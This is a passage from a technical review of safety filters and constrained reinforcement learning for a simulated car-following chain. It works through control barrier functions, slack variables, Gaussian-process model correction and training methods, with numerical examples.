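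The optimisation is even simpler on the five-car chain because the action is a single number. The front condition sets its upper limit and the rear condition sets its lower limit. When the lower limit is below the upper one, solving the QP means clipping the proposed action to the range between them. Only systems with several controls, such as a robot that also steers, need a general solver.

### Acceleration acts too late

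The gap has relative degree 2, meaning that acceleration affects it only through speed, so the filter has little control over whether the next gap meets a condition. Suppose the gap is 4 m, the minimum is 2 m, η is 0.5, and the controlled car is closing at 15 m/s. At that speed, the gap shrinks to 2.5 m after 0.1 seconds, but the condition requires 3 m. Each m/s² of braking over that time leaves the gap only ½ × 0.1² = 0.005 m larger, so making up the missing 0.5 m takes 100 m/s², the limit in the 2019 version. In the discretised equations of Emam and colleagues, which update each position from the current speed, the current acceleration has no effect on the next position.

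Emam and colleagues solve this by building a new margin out of the old one and its rate of change:

$$h^* = \dot h + \gamma_1 h.$$

This quantity includes the speeds, so acceleration affects it directly. As long as $h^*$ is zero or more, $\dot h \ge -\gamma_1 h$ holds, which in turn protects the gap. The filter then applies the barrier condition to $h^*$ in place of $h$, with a second gain: $\dot h^* \ge -\gamma_2 h^*$. Written out, this is

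$$\ddot h + (\gamma_1 + \gamma_2)\,\dot h + \gamma_1\gamma_2\,h \ge 0.$$

This construction, called a cascaded barrier, effectively turns a rule about distance into a rule about distance and closing speed. Emam and colleagues use it on the chain but leave the proof to future work.

Here is a worked example with linear margins, a minimum gap of 3.5 m and both gains equal to 1. Car 3 is 8 m ahead, the controlled car is closing on it at 2 m/s, and car 3 is slowing at 1 m/s². The front margin is 4.5 m and its rate of change is −2 m/s. If the controlled car accelerates at $u$, the second derivative of the margin is −1 − u. The condition becomes

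$$(-1-u) + 2(-2) + 4.5 \ge 0, \quad \text{so} \quad u \le -0.5.$$

Behind, car 5 is 7 m away, travels at constant speed and is closing at 1 m/s. The rear margin is 3.5 m, and the condition is

$$u + 2(-1) + 3.5 \ge 0, \quad \text{so} \quad u \ge -1.5.$$

The controlled car has to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more to avoid colliding with car 3, but at no more than 1.5 m/s² to avoid colliding with car 5. If the learner proposes an acceleration of +1 m/s², the filter changes it to −0.5 m/s².

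| Neighbour | Gap | Closing speed | h | h* | Condition on u (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 3, ahead | 8 m | 2 m/s | 4.5 | 2.5 | at most −0.5 |
| Car 5, behind | 7 m | 1 m/s | 3.5 | 2.5 | at least −1.5 |
| Car 5, if closer | 4 m | 1 m/s | 0.5 | −0.5 | at least +1.5 |

### When the two neighbours leave no room

In the last row of the table, car 5 is only 4 m behind the controlled car, and everything else is unchanged. The rear condition is now $u \ge 1.5$ and the front condition is still $u \le -0.5$. No acceleration satisfies both, so the filter's output depends on the slack.

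Emam and colleagues write the filter with a single slack variable for all the conditions. The filter then minimises the slack by missing both conditions by the same amount, which gives u = +0.5, 1 m/s² short of each requirement. The two shortfalls are not equally dangerous, however. If the car holds +0.5, car 5 comes within 3.5 m of it after about 0.6 seconds. At +1.5, the rear gap would shrink to a minimum of 3.67 m, and the front gap would still be about 6 m at that moment. If each condition had its own slack, with a penalty proportional to its size, every acceleration from −0.5 to +1.5 would require the same total slack, and the filter would leave the learner's +1 unchanged.

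A gap of 4 m does not yet violate the 3.5 m minimum. But the gap is shrinking at 1 m/s, which is too fast with only 0.5 m to spare. $h^*$ is therefore already −0.5, and the car is outside the region that the cascaded barrier protects.

Whether the two conditions clash has nothing to do with how the controlled car drives. Adding the front and rear conditions of the example together gives the requirement for any acceleration to satisfy both:

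$$(a_3 - a_5) + 2\,(v_3 - v_5) + (s_3 - s_5 - 7) \ge 0,$$

where $a_3$ and $a_5$ are the actual accelerations of cars 3 and 5. The position and speed of the controlled car have cancelled out. The left side is +1 in the first case, which is the width of the range from −1.5 to −0.5, and −2 in the second. Since cars 3 and 5 do not react to the controlled car, a learner can neither cause such a clash nor prevent one. This derivation assumes linear margins, the same pair of gains front and rear, and no limit on acceleration. With a limit, a careless approach can cause a clash of its own.

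The scripted drivers make it likely that the two conditions will conflict when the gains are low. With the 2019 driver formulas, car 3 brakes at 78 m/s² when it is travelling at 20 m/s and comes within 5.9 m of car 2. Suppose car 5 is 12 m behind car 3 at the same steady speed. The left side is then −78 + 5 = −73, so no action meets both conditions. Both gains would have to be about 4 for such an action to exist. But higher gains also let the car approach faster and brake later. With gains of 4, a margin of 4.5 m permits a closing speed of 18 m/s, and at that speed the filter must command 72 m/s² of braking. The simulated car can brake that hard, but no real car could. Emam and colleagues give their gains only as symbols, so we can't tell from their paper how often their filter had to use slack.

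Even with the same 3.5 m minimum gap, the way a filter defines the margin also affects whether it can find a solution. The first case of the example had a comfortable solution, but it has none with the squared distances of Emam and colleagues and both gains still at 1, because the front condition becomes u ≤ −1.27 and the rear condition u ≥ −0.77. Far from the minimum, the squared version permits a lower closing speed for the same gain. At a gap of 8 m, it permits about 3.2 m/s, compared with 4.5 m/s for the linear version.

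### Learning the error in the model

All of these calculations need the neighbouring cars' acceleration, which the nominal model predicts incorrectly. Both groups correct the model with Gaussian processes, which estimate an unknown function from noisy measurements and give an uncertainty for each estimate.

After each step of driving, the program subtracts the state the nominal model predicted from the actual state, and the difference is one training measurement of the model's error. To estimate the error in a new state, the Gaussian process weights the stored measurements by how similar their states are to the new one. It returns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which is small where there are many measurements nearby and large where there are few. The filter assumes that the true error lies between $\mu - k\sigma$ and $\mu + k\sigma$ and guards against the worse end of that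 range. A $k$ of 2 corresponds to roughly 95% confidence.

For example, suppose the next gap must again be at least 3 m, and the nominal model predicts 3.2 m for the learner's proposal. Past data suggest that the real gap is 0.1 m smaller than predicted, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The pessimistic prediction is 3.2 − 0.1 − 2 × 0.1 = 2.9 m, so the filter intervenes. The filter becomes less cautious as more data improve the model. Once the standard deviation has fallen to 0.03 m, the pessimistic prediction is 3.04 m and the same proposal passes.

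The computing time for an exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so Cheng and colleagues fit the process only to the latest batch of about 1,000. They update it between episodes, so during the first episode the filter has no measurements, and its protection depends on the nominal model and the uncertainty the designer initially assumed.

Emam and colleagues use the same estimates in a robust CBF, whose condition must hold for every disturbance in a given set. They fit one Gaussian process to each state variable, and the resulting intervals form a box of possible errors. The box contains infinitely many errors, but the condition is linear in the error, so the worst case is always at a corner. Ten state variables give 1,024 corners, but a program can find the worst one directly by taking the more harmful end of each interval, so the robust version needs almost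 no extra computation.

In the worked example, the front condition is $u \le a_3 + 0.5$. If the nominal model puts car 3's acceleration at −1 m/s² but the car slows 10% harder, the correct ceiling is −0.6, and a filter using the nominal model would set it slightly too high, at −0.5. If the Gaussian processes place the acceleration between −1.3 and −0.9, the robust filter uses −1.3 and sets the ceiling at −0.8. This caution narrows the range of accelerations the filter can choose from. If the pessimistic estimate falls below −2 m/s², the ceiling drops below the rear car's floor of −1.5, and the filter has no solution. Uncertainty in the estimate can cause this even when the traffic is no more dangerous than before.

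This kind of estimate is poorly suited to the scripted drivers because their braking is abrupt. Gaussian processes usually assume that similar states have similar errors, and the theory of Emam and colleagues assumes that the disturbance is continuous. With the 2019 driver gains, the command of a car travelling at 20 m/s jumps by about 120 m/s² when the scripted brakes switch on. The nominal model omits an extra 10% of the command, so its error jumps by about 12 m/s² between two nearly identical states. The estimate is likely to be worst at this braking threshold, and the scripted cars stay close to it in slow traffic.

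### What the 2019 guarantee covers

Cheng and colleagues prove that if the QP has a solution with zero slack at every state in the safe set, the filter keeps the cars in that set with probability 1 − δ. Here δ is the chance that the model's error falls outside the assumed interval. With a perfectly known model, the probability is 1. The result does not depend on which learning algorithm proposes the actions or on how good the policy is.

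The other part of the lemma covers filters that sometimes need slack. If the slack never exceeds some $\epsilon_{max}$, the cars stay in a larger set, in which the margin is at least $-\epsilon_{max}/\eta$. Dividing by η accounts for shortfalls that build up over successive steps. With η = 0.5 and a slack of 0.2 m at every step, a car that starts at the minimum gap can fall short by 0.2 m, then 0.3 m, then 0.35 m, approaching 0.4 m, so a minimum gap of 2 m is effectively reduced to 1.6 m. If the slack reaches 1 m, the guaranteed gap is zero, and the lemma no longer rules out contact. The slack must also stay below $\epsilon_{max}$ throughout the larger set, which a designer cannot simply assume.

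The guarantee is conditional on the safe set being a valid one, meaning that a car inside it can always stay inside. Cheng and colleagues call this a significant assumption and note that valid sets are hard to compute. A rule that only requires a gap of 2 m fails the test. If the controlled car is closing at speed $c$ on a car that holds its speed, and it can brake at most at $b$, it needs a gap of at least

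$$2 + \frac{c^2}{2b}$$

metres. With $b$ = 100 m/s² and a closing speed of 20 m/s, this is 4 m. A car that is 3 m away at that speed satisfies the 2 m rule now and will break it whatever it does next. Even the best filter cannot rescue such a car. The traffic can also close the set from outside, when cars 3 and 5 draw too close together.

The error bounds have to be correct too, and the probability in the lemma is easy to mistake for the chance of a safe episode. The proof applies the interval for the model's error at every step, but a standard 95% interval covers only a single prediction. If misses were independent, the chance that 200 predictions in a row all fall inside their 95% intervals would be about 1 in 28,000. Most misses would do no harm, because they would be on the favourable side or would happen while the cars are far apart. But a designer who wants a bound for a whole run has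 to widen the intervals, which leaves the filter less room.

The lemma also assumes motion without randomness, whereas the car experiment adds Gaussian noise to every acceleration. This noise is unbounded, so no finite margin can rule out a violation. Cheng and colleagues still saw no violations in their filtered runs, and Emam and colleagues report none in their experiments. These results are good for the filters, but they do not confirm the theorems, because the chain does not meet several of the theorems' assumptions.

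### Looking further ahead than one step

A QP often becomes infeasible because the car brakes too late. The condition on the next step lets the margin shrink by a fixed fraction, whatever the speed, but the distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) makes this its main objection to existing filters. With its settings, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h, can brake at 6 m/s², and takes a new decision every 0.1 seconds. It covers 1.4 m per step and needs 16 m to stop. If the margin may halve at each step, the condition requires no braking until the margin is 2.8 m. Even if the margin may shrink by only 10% per step, braking starts at about 14 m, which is still too late.

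Ames and colleagues had met the same problem in cruise control in 2014 and added a term for the stopping distance. The 2026 study generalises the idea to many vehicles that also turn. Before accepting an action, its filter simulates what would happen if every vehicle carried out its action for one step and then braked to a standstill along its route. The smallest clearance during this imagined stop is the backup value, $B$, and the filter applies the barrier condition to that:

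$$B_{t+1} \ge (1-\lambda)\,B_t,$$

where λ plays the part of η.

The advantage is that a solution always exists if the vehicles can stop safely at the start. Full braking is then allowed, and after one step of it they can still stop safely, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. Control engineers call this recursive feasibility. The filter computes a correction with a quadratic program (QP) that contains slack, which allows constraints to be violated, and then checks the result against the exact conditions, without slack. If the correction fails, the filter tries up to three repairs and then falls back on braking. It therefore never applies an action that breaks the conditions through slack, whereas the 2019 and 2021 filters can.

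The researchers tested this on ten deliberately unsafe policies, on maps of a roundabout and an intersection, in 60 simulated runs of one minute each. Without a filter, the vehicles had 1.39 collisions per kilometre. Five filters with one-step conditions reduced this to between 0.25 and 1.22. They needed slack in 18% to 59% of steps, and all their collisions followed a step at which the QP had no solution. The new filter had no collisions. Replacing only its look-ahead with a one-step condition led to 0.61 collisions per kilometre, so the look-ahead accounts for the difference.

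Model predictive shielding, an older method, also looks ahead, and it avoided every collision too. It replaces an unsafe action outright with the backup manoeuvre, and it fell back on braking 66 times per 1,000 vehicle-steps. The new filter usually finds a milder correction, and it fell back on braking 3.3 times per 1,000.

This result only partly carries over to the five-car chain. Most of the one-step filters collided mainly with lane edges, which are not a hazard for a car without steering. More importantly, the proof assumes that all vehicles cooperate, broadcast their states without delay, and would brake together in an emergency. Car 5 on the chain does none of this. If the two cars were travelling 6 m apart at the same speed, and the controlled car braked at 6 m/s² while car 5 held its speed, the rear gap would fall below 2 m in about 1.2 seconds. Braking to a standstill is therefore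 not a safe backup on the chain. A filter with the same kind of guarantee would need a different backup, such as a manoeuvre that keeps the car between its neighbours for as long as the model can predict their motion.

Reachability analysis finds every state from which some sequence of actions would keep the car safe against the worst disturbance, rather than relying on one chosen backup manoeuvre. This is the largest possible safe set, so it gives the least restrictive filter. The stopping-distance formula above is a small example, for one car behind another that holds its speed. For more complex vehicle models, the calculation runs over a grid of all possible states, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

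In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replace the grid with a neural network trained on driving data. Five professional drivers made more than 300 attempts in a real car to avoid a stationary obstacle, and the recordings yielded about 4.4 million samples. For a given state, the network estimates the worst safety breach ahead if the car is driven as well as possible from then on, counting both hitting the obstacle and losing control of the car. The region it marks as unsafe extends further in front of the obstacle at higher speeds, as it should.

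They then used the estimate as a cost during training rather than as a filter. The cost is zero while the network rates the state as recoverable and rises the further the state strays beyond that. In simulation on a slippery road, over ten random seeds, policies trained with this cost always got round the obstacle and back into their lane. Policies trained with a cost based only on the present state did so in 70% of runs. Neither group hit the obstacle, so the look-ahead improved recovery from the manoeuvre but had no measurable effect on collisions.

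Jiang and colleagues' task also differs from car-following, because the car escapes by steering while a separate controller regulates its speed. Their network can wrongly rate a state as recoverable, and the method has no safeguard against this error because it doesn't check actions before the car carries them out.

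## What happens when a learner trains behind a safety filter?

In the earlier worked example, the policy proposed an acceleration of +1 m/s² and the filter changed it to −0.5 m/s². The car's motion and reward both resulted from the filtered action. An ordinary learning algorithm, however, attributes them to the proposed action, so it updates the policy as if the car had accelerated at +1 m/s².

The filter would also have turned +5 or +50 into −0.5, with the same result. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. The results don't indicate that +1 is nearer to the permitted range than +50, so the learner has no direction in which to improve.

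Training without the filter and adding it afterwards avoids the problem, but it leaves the learner unprotected during training and can also make the finished policy perform poorly. Miao and colleagues tried this with a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. With the filter added only after training, the robot's mean error was 0.71, compared with 0.20 to 0.36 when the filter was present throughout. With no filter at all, the error was 0.16, but the robot hit the obstacle. The policy trained without the filter had presumably learned a route that the filter then blocked.

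### Adding up the corrections

Cheng and colleagues store the filter's earlier corrections and add them to the policy's output. Suppose that in some state the policy proposes +1 and the filter adds −1.5, so the car carries out −0.5. After the next update, the program adds −1.5 to the policy's output in that state before the filter checks it. If the updated policy outputs +1.2, the sum is −0.3. The filter's limit is still −0.5, so it adds −0.2, and the stored correction becomes −1.7. The learner is now exploring around −0.5, an action that the car has carried out.

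After $k$ updates, the command is

$$u_k = u_k^{RL} + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} u_j^{CBF} + u_k^{CBF},$$

where the sum contains all earlier corrections and the last term is the new one. Computing the sum exactly is impractical because each correction depends on the policy at the time. After 100 updates, the car would have to store about 100 old policies and solve about 100 QPs in sequence at every step. Cheng and colleagues instead train a second neural network to predict the sum from the state, and refit it after each update to the corrections from the latest run. Emam and colleagues call this network the compensator. With it, the car needs only two networks and one QP.

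Even with this approximation, the safety guarantee holds under the same conditions as before, because the filter still checks the total command. If the compensator is inaccurate, the filter has more to correct.

A guarantee on performance may not survive. One of the learning algorithms in the study, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), limits how much each update changes the policy. With the exact sum of corrections, this limits how much worse an update can make the controller:

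$$J_{new} \ge J_{old} - \frac{2\lambda\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta_\pi.$$

Here $J$ is the expected discounted reward, $\delta_\pi$ limits the change in the policy, and $\lambda$ is the largest average advantage or disadvantage, in any state, of taking one step with the new policy instead of the old. Losing this bound matters little in practice because it is very loose. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, the fraction equals $19{,}800\lambda$. The bound also applies to the command before the filter's latest correction, which differs slightly from the command the car executes. Cheng and colleagues argue that the latest correction soon shrinks to zero, and in their pendulum examples it had reached zero by the final policy. For the cars, they report gaps and rewards but not the size of the corrections.

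The experiment on the chain applied the method to TRPO and to deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that reuses stored experience. The filtered learners, TRPO-CBF and DDPG-CBF, had no violations during training, while almost all trials without a filter had collisions. TRPO-CBF also learned faster than plain TRPO and reached higher rewards. DDPG-CBF did better than plain DDPG, but neither found a good controller.

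These experiments don't show whether the compensator helps. They compare learners that have both a filter and a compensator with learners that have neither, so the filter alone might account for the whole improvement. Emam and colleagues later included a learner with a filter but no compensator.

### Differentiating through the filter

Emam and colleagues object that the compensator only approximates the filter and could mislead the learner if the approximation is poor. They also point out that the learning algorithm still treats the filter as an unknown part of the environment. They propose computing the learner's losses from the executed action instead.

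Emam and colleagues use soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains two kinds of network. The actor is the policy, and it picks actions partly at random. The critic estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given state, and training shifts the actor towards actions with high estimates. Normally, both networks are trained using the proposed action. Emam and colleagues instead train the critic on the executed action, $u^{RL} + u^S$, where $u^{RL}$ is the proposed action and $u^S$ is the filter's correction. To train the actor, they also calculate how the executed action would change if the proposal changed slightly, by differentiating the conditions that the solution of the QP must satisfy. This slows training, because each update involves solving a batch of QPs, but a car on the road still solves only one per step.

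On the chain, the filter clips a single number to a range, so this derivative is 1 when the proposal passes unchanged and 0 when the filter clips it. (With linear margins, a squared slack penalty of weight $l$ and one active condition, the 0 becomes $1/(1+l)$, which is nearly zero for large $l$.) When the filter intervenes, differentiating through it therefore gives the actor almost no information about which way to change its proposal. The actor can still learn from the steps before an intervention, because the critic can predict the heavy braking. SAC also samples its actions at random, so some proposals in the same state may fall inside the permitted range and provide a useful gradient.

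Emam and colleagues also add model-generated data. The program picks states that the car has already visited, chooses filtered actions for them, and predicts the next states with the nominal model and the Gaussian processes. It stores these imagined transitions in a separate memory, and in the printed algorithm the model-based learner trains only on that memory. The imagined runs are short because prediction errors accumulate. Emam's earlier code, *SAC RCBF*, defaults to 20 starting states and a single step from each.

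This works only if the program can calculate the reward of an imagined step. It can on the chain, because the reward depends only on the squared acceleration. Emam and colleagues acknowledge that when the reward and safety conditions are known in advance, another reasonable choice is model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at each step. They prefer reinforcement learning because a trained policy takes little computation to run, whereas planning is usually fast enough only if the optimisation problem is convex. But planning on the chain is convex when the margins are linear and the other cars' paths are predicted, so the task does not need their method, although it is convenient for testing it.

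### Results on the chain and on a robot

Emam and colleagues compared four learners, all behind a robust CBF filter:

| Learner | Compensator | Differentiable filter | Model-generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | no | no | no |
| Baseline adapted from Cheng and colleagues | yes | no | no |
| Model-free version of the new method | no | yes | no |
| Model-based version of the new method | no | yes | yes |

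Each learner ran with ten random seeds on the chain and on a task where a wheeled robot drives past circular obstacles to a goal. No safety violations occurred on either task. Every learner had the same kind of filter, so this result is evidence for the filter but not for any one learning method over another.

On the chain, both versions of the new method learned in far fewer episodes than the baselines. Emam and colleagues single out the plain baseline, which has no compensator, for failing to learn a meaningful policy in several of its ten trials. This is some evidence that the compensator is useful. On the robot task, all four learners reached a good policy. The model-based version learned fastest, but the model-free version was only slightly ahead of the baselines, so a differentiable filter by itself helped little there.

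Some of the new method's lead may come from its training settings. In the published code, the commands for the chain run two updates per step for the model-based learner, each using 512 stored transitions, but only one update using 256 for the baselines. If the published curves used these settings, the new method processed four times as much data for each step of driving. The repository is marked as deprecated in favour of a newer one, so the final experiments may have used different settings.

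The compensator baseline may also have been at a disadvantage. The code multiplies the compensator's training targets by the car's acceleration limit, although the corrections appear to be in m/s² already. If the limit is 1, this has no effect. With a limit of 10, a correction of −1.5 would become a target of −15. The network's lowest possible output is −1, which the program scales to −10. The compensator would therefore learn to brake at full strength where a mild correction was enough.

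### Why the chain is the harder case

Emam and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to how the filter's corrections change. Around a round obstacle, the correction changes smoothly as the robot moves, and a learner can pick up the pattern without any information about the filter. On the chain, the filter can suddenly make the controlled car brake or accelerate hard. If the learner treats the filter as part of the environment, the car's response to the same command appears to change abruptly.

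A calculation shows how abruptly the filter can intervene. The commands in *SAC RCBF* set the barrier gain to 20. Suppose that both stages of the cascaded barrier use this value, the margins are linear, and car 3 holds a constant speed. The controlled car is closing on car 3 at 2 m/s, with 3 m to spare above the minimum gap, and car 5 is too far away to matter. A driver who brakes at 1 m/s² for two seconds stops closing with 1 m to spare, and the control effort added up over time is 2.

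If the policy instead outputs zero throughout and leaves the braking to the filter, the car coasts until 0.2 m is left. The filter's braking then rises from zero to about 15 m/s² within 0.05 seconds. The total effort is 20, ten times as much for the same change of speed, because the filter minimises the correction at each step rather than the effort over the whole manoeuvre.

The policy proposed zero the whole time, but the penalty for that proposal went from 0 to about 216 in a twentieth of a second. A critic trained on proposals has to learn this jump from experience. If it is trained on executed actions instead, the immediate penalty is the square of the action, which is much easier to learn. In either case, the critic still has to predict the future, which the scripted cars' sudden braking makes difficult.

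This also explains how a learner could get stuck. Near car 3, the filter overrides the policy's proposal, so changing the proposal slightly makes no difference. The policy has to change its behaviour a second or two earlier, when coasting still carries no penalty. To discover this, the learner must connect the later penalty to the earlier decision. A differentiable filter helps with this only indirectly, through the critic, and Emam and colleagues do not report a test that separates the effect of training the critic from that of training the actor.

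### Learning how cautious the filter should be

In *Opt-ODENet*, Miao and colleagues train a neural network and the filter's barrier gain together by differentiating through each simulated run. The network proposes an acceleration, and the filter corrects it by solving a QP. The training loss is positive whenever the gap to car 3 approaches the target more slowly than a chosen rate.

Learning the gain lets the program improve even while the filter is active. At those moments, changing the network's proposal has no effect on the car, as in Emam's method, but changing the gain moves the acceleration limit. In the worked example, both gains equal 1 and the limit is −0.5 m/s², so the car must brake. Raising both gains to 1.1 moves the limit to about 0.05 m/s², and the car no longer has to brake.

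On the chain, the proposing network had hidden layers of 128, 64, 32 and 12 units and trained for 400 rounds. Miao and colleagues tried three settings of the barrier, each written as a pair of numbers. The pairs fit the cascaded barrier if the first number is the sum of its two gains and the second is their product. On this reading, both gains are 1 in the fixed setting {2, 1} and 30 in the fixed setting {60, 900}. The learned setting is printed as {18.6, 96.04}, but the 18.6 may be a misprint, since two gains of 9.8 would give {19.6, 96.04}.

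| Setting | Equivalent gain | Result on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| {2, 1}, fixed | 1 | training broke down |
| {60, 900}, fixed | 30 | no violations, but less time in the target range than with the learned setting |
| {18.6, 96.04}, learned | about 9.8 | most time in the target range |

Miao and colleagues explain the breakdown at the lowest setting by a conflict between the front and rear safety conditions. A calculation from the printed driver formulas supports this. Car 3 slows at 143 m/s² when it is travelling at 3 m/s and its brake switches on at a gap of 6.5 m. Suppose car 5 is 13 m behind it at the same steady speed and the minimum gap is 3.5 m (the paper gives no value). The two conditions are compatible only if the gain is at least 4.9, so a gain of 1 is far too low, while 9.8 and 30 are high enough. The printed QP also has no slack variable, so it has no solution when the conditions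 conflict.

But a higher gain also makes the filter react later, which Miao and colleagues suggest can produce a worse path. They conclude that the best gain depends on where the target lies relative to the other cars. The experiment tested only two fixed settings, one of which failed, so it doesn't show whether learning the gain beats trying a few values by hand. The same is true of the robot task, where the error was 0.36 at a gain of 5, 0.25 at 10, and 0.20 at the learned value of 13.4. A fixed gain of 13 might have done just as well.

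### Is it better to put the filter in the policy or in the environment?

Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways of training behind a safety filter. In one, the learner treats the filter as part of the environment and credits the outcome to the action it proposed. In the other, the filter is the last layer of the policy, and the learner differentiates through it. The researchers proved that the best achievable performance is the same either way. Even the individual updates are identical for some algorithms, including advantage actor-critic (A2C), which samples actions from a probability distribution and uses a critic that rates states instead of actions.

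The approaches differ for algorithms with a deterministic policy. Markgraf and colleagues tested one, TD3, on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and building energy control, with seven training runs per method. Differentiating through the filter was slightly better on the pendulum and clearly worse on the other three, where several runs failed to converge because of the zero derivative described above. A critic that rates proposed actions has the same problem in theory, since all clipped proposals should get the same rating. In practice, the critic's ratings are never exact, and the errors can leave enough slope for the policy to keep updating.

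A common remedy is to penalise the policy for the size of the correction. Suppose the filter turns two proposals, +1 and 0, into −0.5. Under Emam's reward, both score −0.25. Subtracting the square of the correction as well changes the scores to −2.5 and −0.5, which pushes the policy towards the permitted range. With penalties of this kind, at least one version of the differentiable approach matched or beat the alternative on every task, though Markgraf and colleagues report each method at its best penalty weight. The differentiable approach took 3 to 12 times as long to compute, mostly because of the general-purpose software that differentiates the QP. On the chain, this extra time is avoidable because clipping a number needs no solver.

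These results seem to conflict with the clear advantage that Emam and colleagues found on the chain. However, Markgraf and colleagues did not test SAC or a driving task, and SAC's random actions may reduce the problem. Emam's method also changed both the derivative and the critic, which learned from executed actions. Together, the two studies suggest that differentiating through a filter does not reliably improve results by itself.

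More recent work still uses both approaches. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the executed action, because otherwise the critic assigns outcomes to actions that never happened. *FAITH* (2026), a method for systems as complex as humanoid robots, updates its policy on the proposed action using returns from filtered runs, so that the policy adapts to the filter's interventions.

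The better action to record, proposed or executed, depends partly on whether the learner reuses old data. Emam's filter changes during training as its Gaussian processes improve. A record that +1 led to a certain result becomes outdated once the filter would replace +1 with something other than −0.5, while a record of the executed −0.5 remains correct. *FAITH* largely avoids this problem by training its policy only on fresh runs.

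### A policy fitted to its filter

A filter could also limit how good the policy eventually becomes, by blocking actions that the best safe policy would take. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that this does not happen if the filter is permissive enough. In its experiments, a filter based on simulated look-ahead had no violations on two tasks over five random seeds, and on one of them the learner got more reward than standard SAC. The theorem covers performance after unlimited training, not how fast the policy learns. On the chain, a low barrier gain or a very uncertain model could make a filter too restrictive for the result to apply.

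A policy that does well behind one filter may also do badly behind another. Emam and colleagues trained their robot with one set of obstacles, then tested it without further training on 200 new layouts. The robot reached its goal in 17% of them, compared with 21% for the plain baseline and 81% for a policy trained with no obstacles or filter. The critic had learned to assign low values to places near the original obstacles, and the policy kept avoiding those places after the obstacles were gone.

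To fix this, they changed how the critic estimates future value. It still learns from the action that the robot executed, but it estimates the value of the next state as if the filter would not alter the next proposed action. The filter itself is unchanged, so it still protects the robot during training. With this change, the robot reached the goal in 63% of the new layouts. On a simulated quadcopter, the same change raised the success rate from 52% to 69%.

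Emam and colleagues did not run this test on the chain. A policy trained there with a minimum gap of 3.5 m would have learned to time its braking for that gap, so it might brake too early behind a filter set to 2 m or too late behind one set to 5 m.

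## What happens when safety is built into the training objective?

Training can also include safety in the objective, so that the policy learns to favour safe actions and a filter has less to correct or becomes unnecessary. Without a filter, nothing checks an action before the car carries it out, so the car's safety depends entirely on what the policy has learned.

### Limiting the average cost

Most methods of this kind use the budget on expected total cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm that applies the budget inside every update of the policy. In the simplified form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives, CPO looks for the change $\Delta\theta$ in the policy's weights that solves

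$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; g^\top \Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C + b^\top \Delta\theta \le \xi, \qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta \le \delta_\theta.$$

Here $J_C$ is the policy's current expected cost, $\xi$ is the budget, and $g$ and $b$ estimate how the reward and the cost respond to a change in the weights. The last constraint keeps the new policy's behaviour close to the old one's. If the expected cost is 8 and the budget is 10, an update may raise the estimated cost by at most 2. If the expected cost is 13, the update has to lower it by 3, or by as much as the last constraint allows if that is less.

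The estimates come from runs of the old policy, so the new policy can still exceed the budget. The 2017 paper bounds how far a single update can overshoot, and so guarantees approximate compliance.

PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian subtract λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ while the cost is above the budget and lowering it while the cost is below. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a simpler relative of TRPO. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the policy may exceed the budget while λ is still settling, and that these methods should not be confused with a hard safety filter.

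A policy can meet its cost budget exactly and still crash. Suppose each step lasts 0.02 seconds, every step with a gap below 2.5 m has a cost of 1, and the budget is an average of 25 per episode. One policy lets the gap dip to 2.4 m for half a second in each of two episodes, for a cost of 25 each time. Another keeps the gap above 2.5 m throughout the first episode and incurs no cost. In the second, it closes on car 3 at a steady 2.5 m/s, and the gap goes from 2.5 m to zero in one second. If the episode ends on contact, its cost is 50, so this policy also averages 25 and meets the budget despite hitting the car ahead.

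Penalizing deeper violations more heavily would distinguish these two policies. The limit would still apply to an average across episodes, though, so enough uneventful episodes could offset a crash.

### Checking the policy on replayed states

Zhao and colleagues made the same objection in 2023 and replaced the budget with conditions that the policy should meet at every state. Their Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic (BLAC) builds on SAC, which keeps a memory of past driving called a replay buffer. At each training step, the program draws a random batch of states from the buffer. For each one, it computes the action that the current policy would take there, ignoring the action on record, and predicts the next state with the nominal model and a Gaussian process correction. It then measures how far the prediction falls short of the barrier condition, and averages over the batch:

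$$m = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; (1-\eta)\,h(x_t) - h(\hat x_{t+1})\big)\Big].$$

In this version, the learner sets the car's speed directly. Suppose that in a replayed state the gap to car 3 is 10 cm above the minimum, car 3 is moving at 1 m/s, and the policy picks 5 m/s. Over 0.02 seconds the gap shrinks by 8 cm, so the predicted margin is 2 cm. With η = 0.5, the condition requires 5 cm, so the shortfall is 3 cm. A filter would have immediately lowered the speed to 3.5 m/s, whereas BLAC adjusts the policy's weights so that it will pick a lower speed in such states in future.

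The other condition concerns the target gap of 9 m to 10 m. A separate network, the Lyapunov network, estimates $L$, the discounted sum of the car's future distances from a gap of 9.5 m. The condition is

$$L(\hat x_{t+1}) \le (1-\beta)\,L(x_t),$$

so with β = 0.1 and a present value of 40, the next value may be at most 36. Control engineers call such a function a control Lyapunov function (CLF). It resembles the energy of a pendulum with friction, which runs down until the pendulum hangs still. The condition is useful because the reward's bonus for being on target is the same, zero, at a gap of 11 m and at 30 m. $L$ falls steadily as the car approaches the target.

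To combine the conditions with the reward, Zhao and colleagues use the augmented Lagrangian method. *CSPO* (2026) treats it as a family of its own, beside primal-dual methods such as PPO-Lagrangian, penalty methods and trust-region methods such as CPO. The policy minimises

$$-V + \sum_i \Big(\lambda_i m_i + \frac{\rho_i}{2}\, m_i^2\Big),$$

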